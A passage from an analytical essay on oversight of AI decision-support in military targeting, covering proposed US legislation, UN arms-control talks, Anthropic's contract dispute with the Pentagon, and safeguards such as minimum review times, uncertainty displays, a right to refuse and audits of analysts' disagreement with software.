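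*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that a Senate committee finished in June. The bill would require the Pentagon to ensure that personnel "exercise" appropriate levels of judgement, whereas the directive only requires weapons that allow it. Systems would have to record the data and logic behind target selection, and the Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses. Such records would help with the problem in Iraq, where the military could not tell which strikes had used AI. The House version gives the Pentagon more discretion, and Liang considered the Senate text's passage uncertain.

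### From voluntary principles to a halt

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. The declaration is not legally binding. It covers decision support, and endorsing states say they will train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and guard against automation bias. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) criticises this and similar initiatives for abstract language about "responsibility", which may obscure states' existing duties.

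The ICRC gives more detailed advice in the 16 recommendations attached to its 2025 submission to the United Nations. Under these recommendations, the analyst's screen in the Airwars story should show how much each piece of evidence counted towards Christo's score of seven and how recent the data were, and the analyst should be able to challenge the score. The score could not be the only basis for a decision, so the analyst would have to check it against all other reasonably available intelligence, which might mean waiting for the translator. Afterwards, a review should examine whether the software was right and how the analyst responded to it.

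Two campaigning organisations want to stop the software from producing the score, at least for now. In 2026 the British group Article 36 called on states to stop using AI as a basis for target recommendations until there are international rules. Article 36's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* says those rules should prevent AI from being the "primary basis" for life-and-death decisions. Human Rights Watch wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. States could lift it once they met several conditions, including explainable systems and a pace of work "within the cognitive capacities of users".

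The difference between "sole" and "primary" matters in practice. An analyst who spends five minutes confirming that Christo's phone is in the building has consulted a second source, so the score is no longer the sole basis for the strike. But it remains the primary basis, because the phone's location doesn't show that Christo is a fighter.

A halt would save lives only if armed forces then attacked fewer people or chose their targets better. In Gaza it would probably have prevented many strikes on junior militants, but done less to stop the bombing of buildings without regard to who was inside. A halt could also remove useful tools, such as software that warns of a school. Article 36's halt is aimed at systems that generate, identify or recommend targets, so it seems to leave room for such software. Under the Human Rights Watch moratorium, states would have to decide whether such a warning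 counts as a basis for a targeting decision.

Article 36 replies that imagined benefits should not outweigh actual harm, and that the pattern so far is more attacks with little human evaluation. That fits the officers' accounts of Gaza well, though the figures from Somalia can't separate the effect of the software from that of the looser rules. The group also wants people to have the right to keep their personal data out of these systems. An army is unlikely to honour that request from someone it suspects of fighting for the enemy, but a government could forbid technology companies to hand over the data.

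### What the United Nations has agreed

The UN discusses AI decision support and autonomous weapons in separate forums. States and other groups held informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, under a General Assembly resolution. Human Rights Watch saw the exchanges as a chance to set the agenda for later talks, which is a much earlier stage than negotiating rules.

The talks on autonomous weapons are older and more formal. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. A group of governmental experts has discussed the subject for years, and supporters of a treaty hoped that the convention's review conference in November 2026 would instruct the group to start negotiating one. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* suggested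 strong support, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

The conference did not agree to negotiate prohibitions and restrictions on AI weapons. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at about two in the morning on the last night, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to elaborate an instrument by consensus, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear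 negotiating mandate. Løvold, who favours a treaty, thinks states will have to pursue one elsewhere.

Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not have covered Lavender or Maven, because in both cases a person approves the target. A state could comply with such a treaty by keeping an officer who approves every target the system recommends.

### The case for relying on existing law

According to JURIST, Russia argued at the conference that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous technologies, and the United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty. This reasoning applies at least as strongly to decision support, because the duties to verify targets and avoid excessive harm bind the people who plan an attack, whatever tools they use. An officer who bombs a house because of an unchecked score has already broken the law, so a new treaty would repeat an existing prohibition.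 Rules about particular kinds of software might also become outdated, or prohibit a tool that protects civilians better than the staff it replaced.

The Minab strike supports part of this argument, because UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe a war crime had been committed without needing a treaty on AI. The ICRC also starts from existing law. It wants a new treaty on autonomous weapons, but for other military uses of AI it suggests new legal instruments, guidance or policy "where necessary".

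The existing duties depend heavily on what was feasible, and the attacker usually has most of the evidence about that. Human Rights Watch argues that, under current law, an armed force that chooses a faster method can't use the resulting time pressure to excuse poor checks. A government could reply that operational needs also affect what is feasible. If states adopted Human Rights Watch's principle as a written rule, a commander would know before an attack that planning 1,000 strikes for the first day also means finding enough people to check them.

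### Anthropic's attempt to set limits by contract

A supplier can also try to limit what an armed force does with its product. Anthropic sold its Claude models to the Pentagon with safeguards against their use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to make vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed the safeguards, and in February and March the Pentagon took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions against it, including designating the company a supply-chain risk.

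In August a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to a note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Both courts ruled on how the government may treat a supplier and did not decide how much human judgement a strike needs.

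The June memorandum has made such limits harder to write into any contract. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can block the use of an AI system that their personnel depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, subject to temporary waivers. Nguyen and Horowitz, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, note that many consider the rule on ending contracts a response to the Anthropic dispute.

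The government's concern about dependence is reasonable, because a company that could switch off a system during an operation might endanger soldiers, and civilians too if the system was checking for their presence. But a company that refuses certain uses before it signs a contract doesn't create that danger, because the buyer can go elsewhere. That also makes contracts a weak form of regulation, since the limit disappears when another supplier accepts the work.

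Anthropic's two exclusions would not have prevented the use of Claude for decision support, such as its reported role in ranking targets in Iran. Amodei did not know whether Claude had played any part in the Minab strike, and a supplier that can't see how a customer uses its model will struggle to enforce any limit on that use.

### Minimum review time

An armed force can change how its staff use the software without waiting for a treaty. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, has published draft procedures for individual units because the army's formal doctrine does not yet include any.

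One option is to set a minimum time for each decision. The ICRC recommends something less strict, "tactical patience", which may involve deliberately slowing down at certain points. The experimental support is slight, since extra seconds made the Belgian cadets and officers feel only a little more responsible. Extra time also helps only if there is evidence to examine, and Holbrook's participants had none left.

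A ten-minute minimum review for each planned target would mainly require more staff. An operator who approves 80 targets an hour spends 45 seconds on each, and the minimum would reduce that to six an hour. But nine people working eight-hour shifts could give ten minutes to every target in a force that strikes 430 a day. The delay would do much more harm if the target were a rocket crew about to fire. Any workable rule would need an exception for urgent threats, and staff under pressure would be tempted to call everything urgent. Armed forces are also trying to speed up targeting. The British army presented its Project ASGARD, which it tried out in Estonia in 2025, as a way to cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes.

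A minimum time leaves room for moral judgement as well as fact-checking, but people may not use the time for either. The Israeli officer who listened to families before clearing strikes had time to think about those families.

### Judging before seeing the advice

A rule could instead require analysts to record their own assessment before the software shows its answer, so that there is evidence of what they originally thought. Participants in several of the experiments answered first, and many still changed their minds after seeing the advice. None of these experiments included a group that saw the advice first, so they don't show whether answering first reduces deference.

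In targeting, the first judgement is also hard to keep independent. The analyst in Christo's case looks at his phone only because an alert directed them to it, so they already have a reason to suspect him before they make their own judgement. A supervisor could mix in files that the software had not flagged, without telling the analyst which were which. This would take a lot of time, because the analyst would have to read the intelligence that the software was meant to summarise. An armed force might reserve this check for strikes on people in their homes, or for a random sample of cases.

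The measure mainly protects accuracy, but a version of it could also protect moral weighing. Before seeing the software's casualty estimate, a commander could write down what killing this particular man would achieve. The estimate would then be less likely to anchor the commander's view of the target's value. The commander should not write down an acceptable number of deaths, because that number could become another cut-off.

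### Displays of uncertainty and civilian presence

Of the proposed changes, a better display adds the least delay, since reading a date or a range takes seconds, though following up on what it shows takes longer. The Vincennes and Minab cases both suggest that a few well-placed words might have helped, such as "ascending" beside the aircraft's track or the date when someone last checked the school's record.

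Experimental results are less encouraging. The risk scale in the Belgian pilot brought no clear improvement and made participants feel less responsible. Explanations made the Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* more willing to follow the software, which helps only when its output is good.

Designers should also consider how users will interpret a blank space on the screen, given how some Central Command staff read the absence of a warning. The label "civilian use not checked" would have been harder to misread than a blank space. Such a label would improve factual assessment and could prompt compassion, but only in an officer who is free to act on it.

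### A right to refuse

The ICRC wants users to be able to challenge an output. A right to refuse would go further by letting a person decline to approve a strike without punishment, even when the output is correct and the target is lawful. It would protect moral judgement more directly than any other measure in this section, because it would cover reluctance to kill a lawful target, such as the man holding up his trousers, as well as mistaken identification. National law might have to change first, since American military law can punish a soldier who wilfully fails to engage the enemy.

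It is uncertain how often people would use the right to refuse. Participants in the delivery-drone experiment hardly ever rejected the only action left to them, though they had little to gain by rejecting it. The officers' accounts of Gaza do not suggest that refusals slowed the bombing. A refusal may also achieve little if someone else takes over, as the sergeant did when Graves handed him the rifle. To prevent this, a rule could require the next person to read the reasons for the refusal and answer them in writing.

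The right to refuse causes delay only when someone uses it. A refusal may then delay a strike by a few minutes or lose the chance to strike. It can also shift danger onto other soldiers, as Grant's mercy did. Armed forces could limit the right to cases where the target poses no immediate threat, which is when Renic thinks mercy can be justified.

### Training

Nearly everyone supports training, including the ICRC, the Political Declaration and the June memorandum, which orders a new AI curriculum for national security staff. Training takes time before a war but hardly any during one. The evidence that it works is mixed. The West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than civilians did, though perhaps not because of their training, and experience did not make the naval officers Heller cites less biased.

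Knowing what a particular system can't do may matter more than general warnings about automation bias. Before the Minab strike, an hour of training on the checks Maven did not perform might have been more useful than a course on AI. Exercises could also include outputs that instructors know to be wrong, with the answers given to staff afterwards, because staff rarely find out from real strikes that they were mistaken.

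Such training improves accuracy, but moral judgement needs a different kind of practice, such as deciding hard cases without an AI recommendation and defending the decision to colleagues. The Senate's draft bill would have the Pentagon assess how AI affects the retention of "essential warfighter skills", and those skills could include moral judgement.

### Audits of disagreement

Commanders could also count how often their staff reject the software's recommendations. This adds almost nothing to the time a strike takes, but the number is easy to misread. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. One team rejects 50, including 40 of the wrong ones, and lets ten errors through. Another team, worried about looking too compliant, rejects 50 at random, which on average catches two or three errors and lets about 47 through. Both teams have a disagreement rate of 5%.

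The audit therefore needs cases with known answers. Airport security services test their screeners by inserting images of weapons into scans of ordinary bags. A targeting staff could do the same with false files, provided that no data from them could reach a weapon. If analysts approved 12 of 20 false files, their commander would know that they had missed more than half of the planted errors. No published experiment has tested this method on targeting staff, and analysts would spend some of their time on targets that don't exist.

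These tests can measure only accuracy, because nobody can plant a case with a known answer about whether four civilian deaths are excessive. But a commander could still learn something about moral judgement from a log of why people refused strikes. If staff had approved 1,000 strikes that they expected to kill civilians, and had never refused one because of expected civilian deaths, the commander would have good reason to ask whether anyone felt able to refuse.
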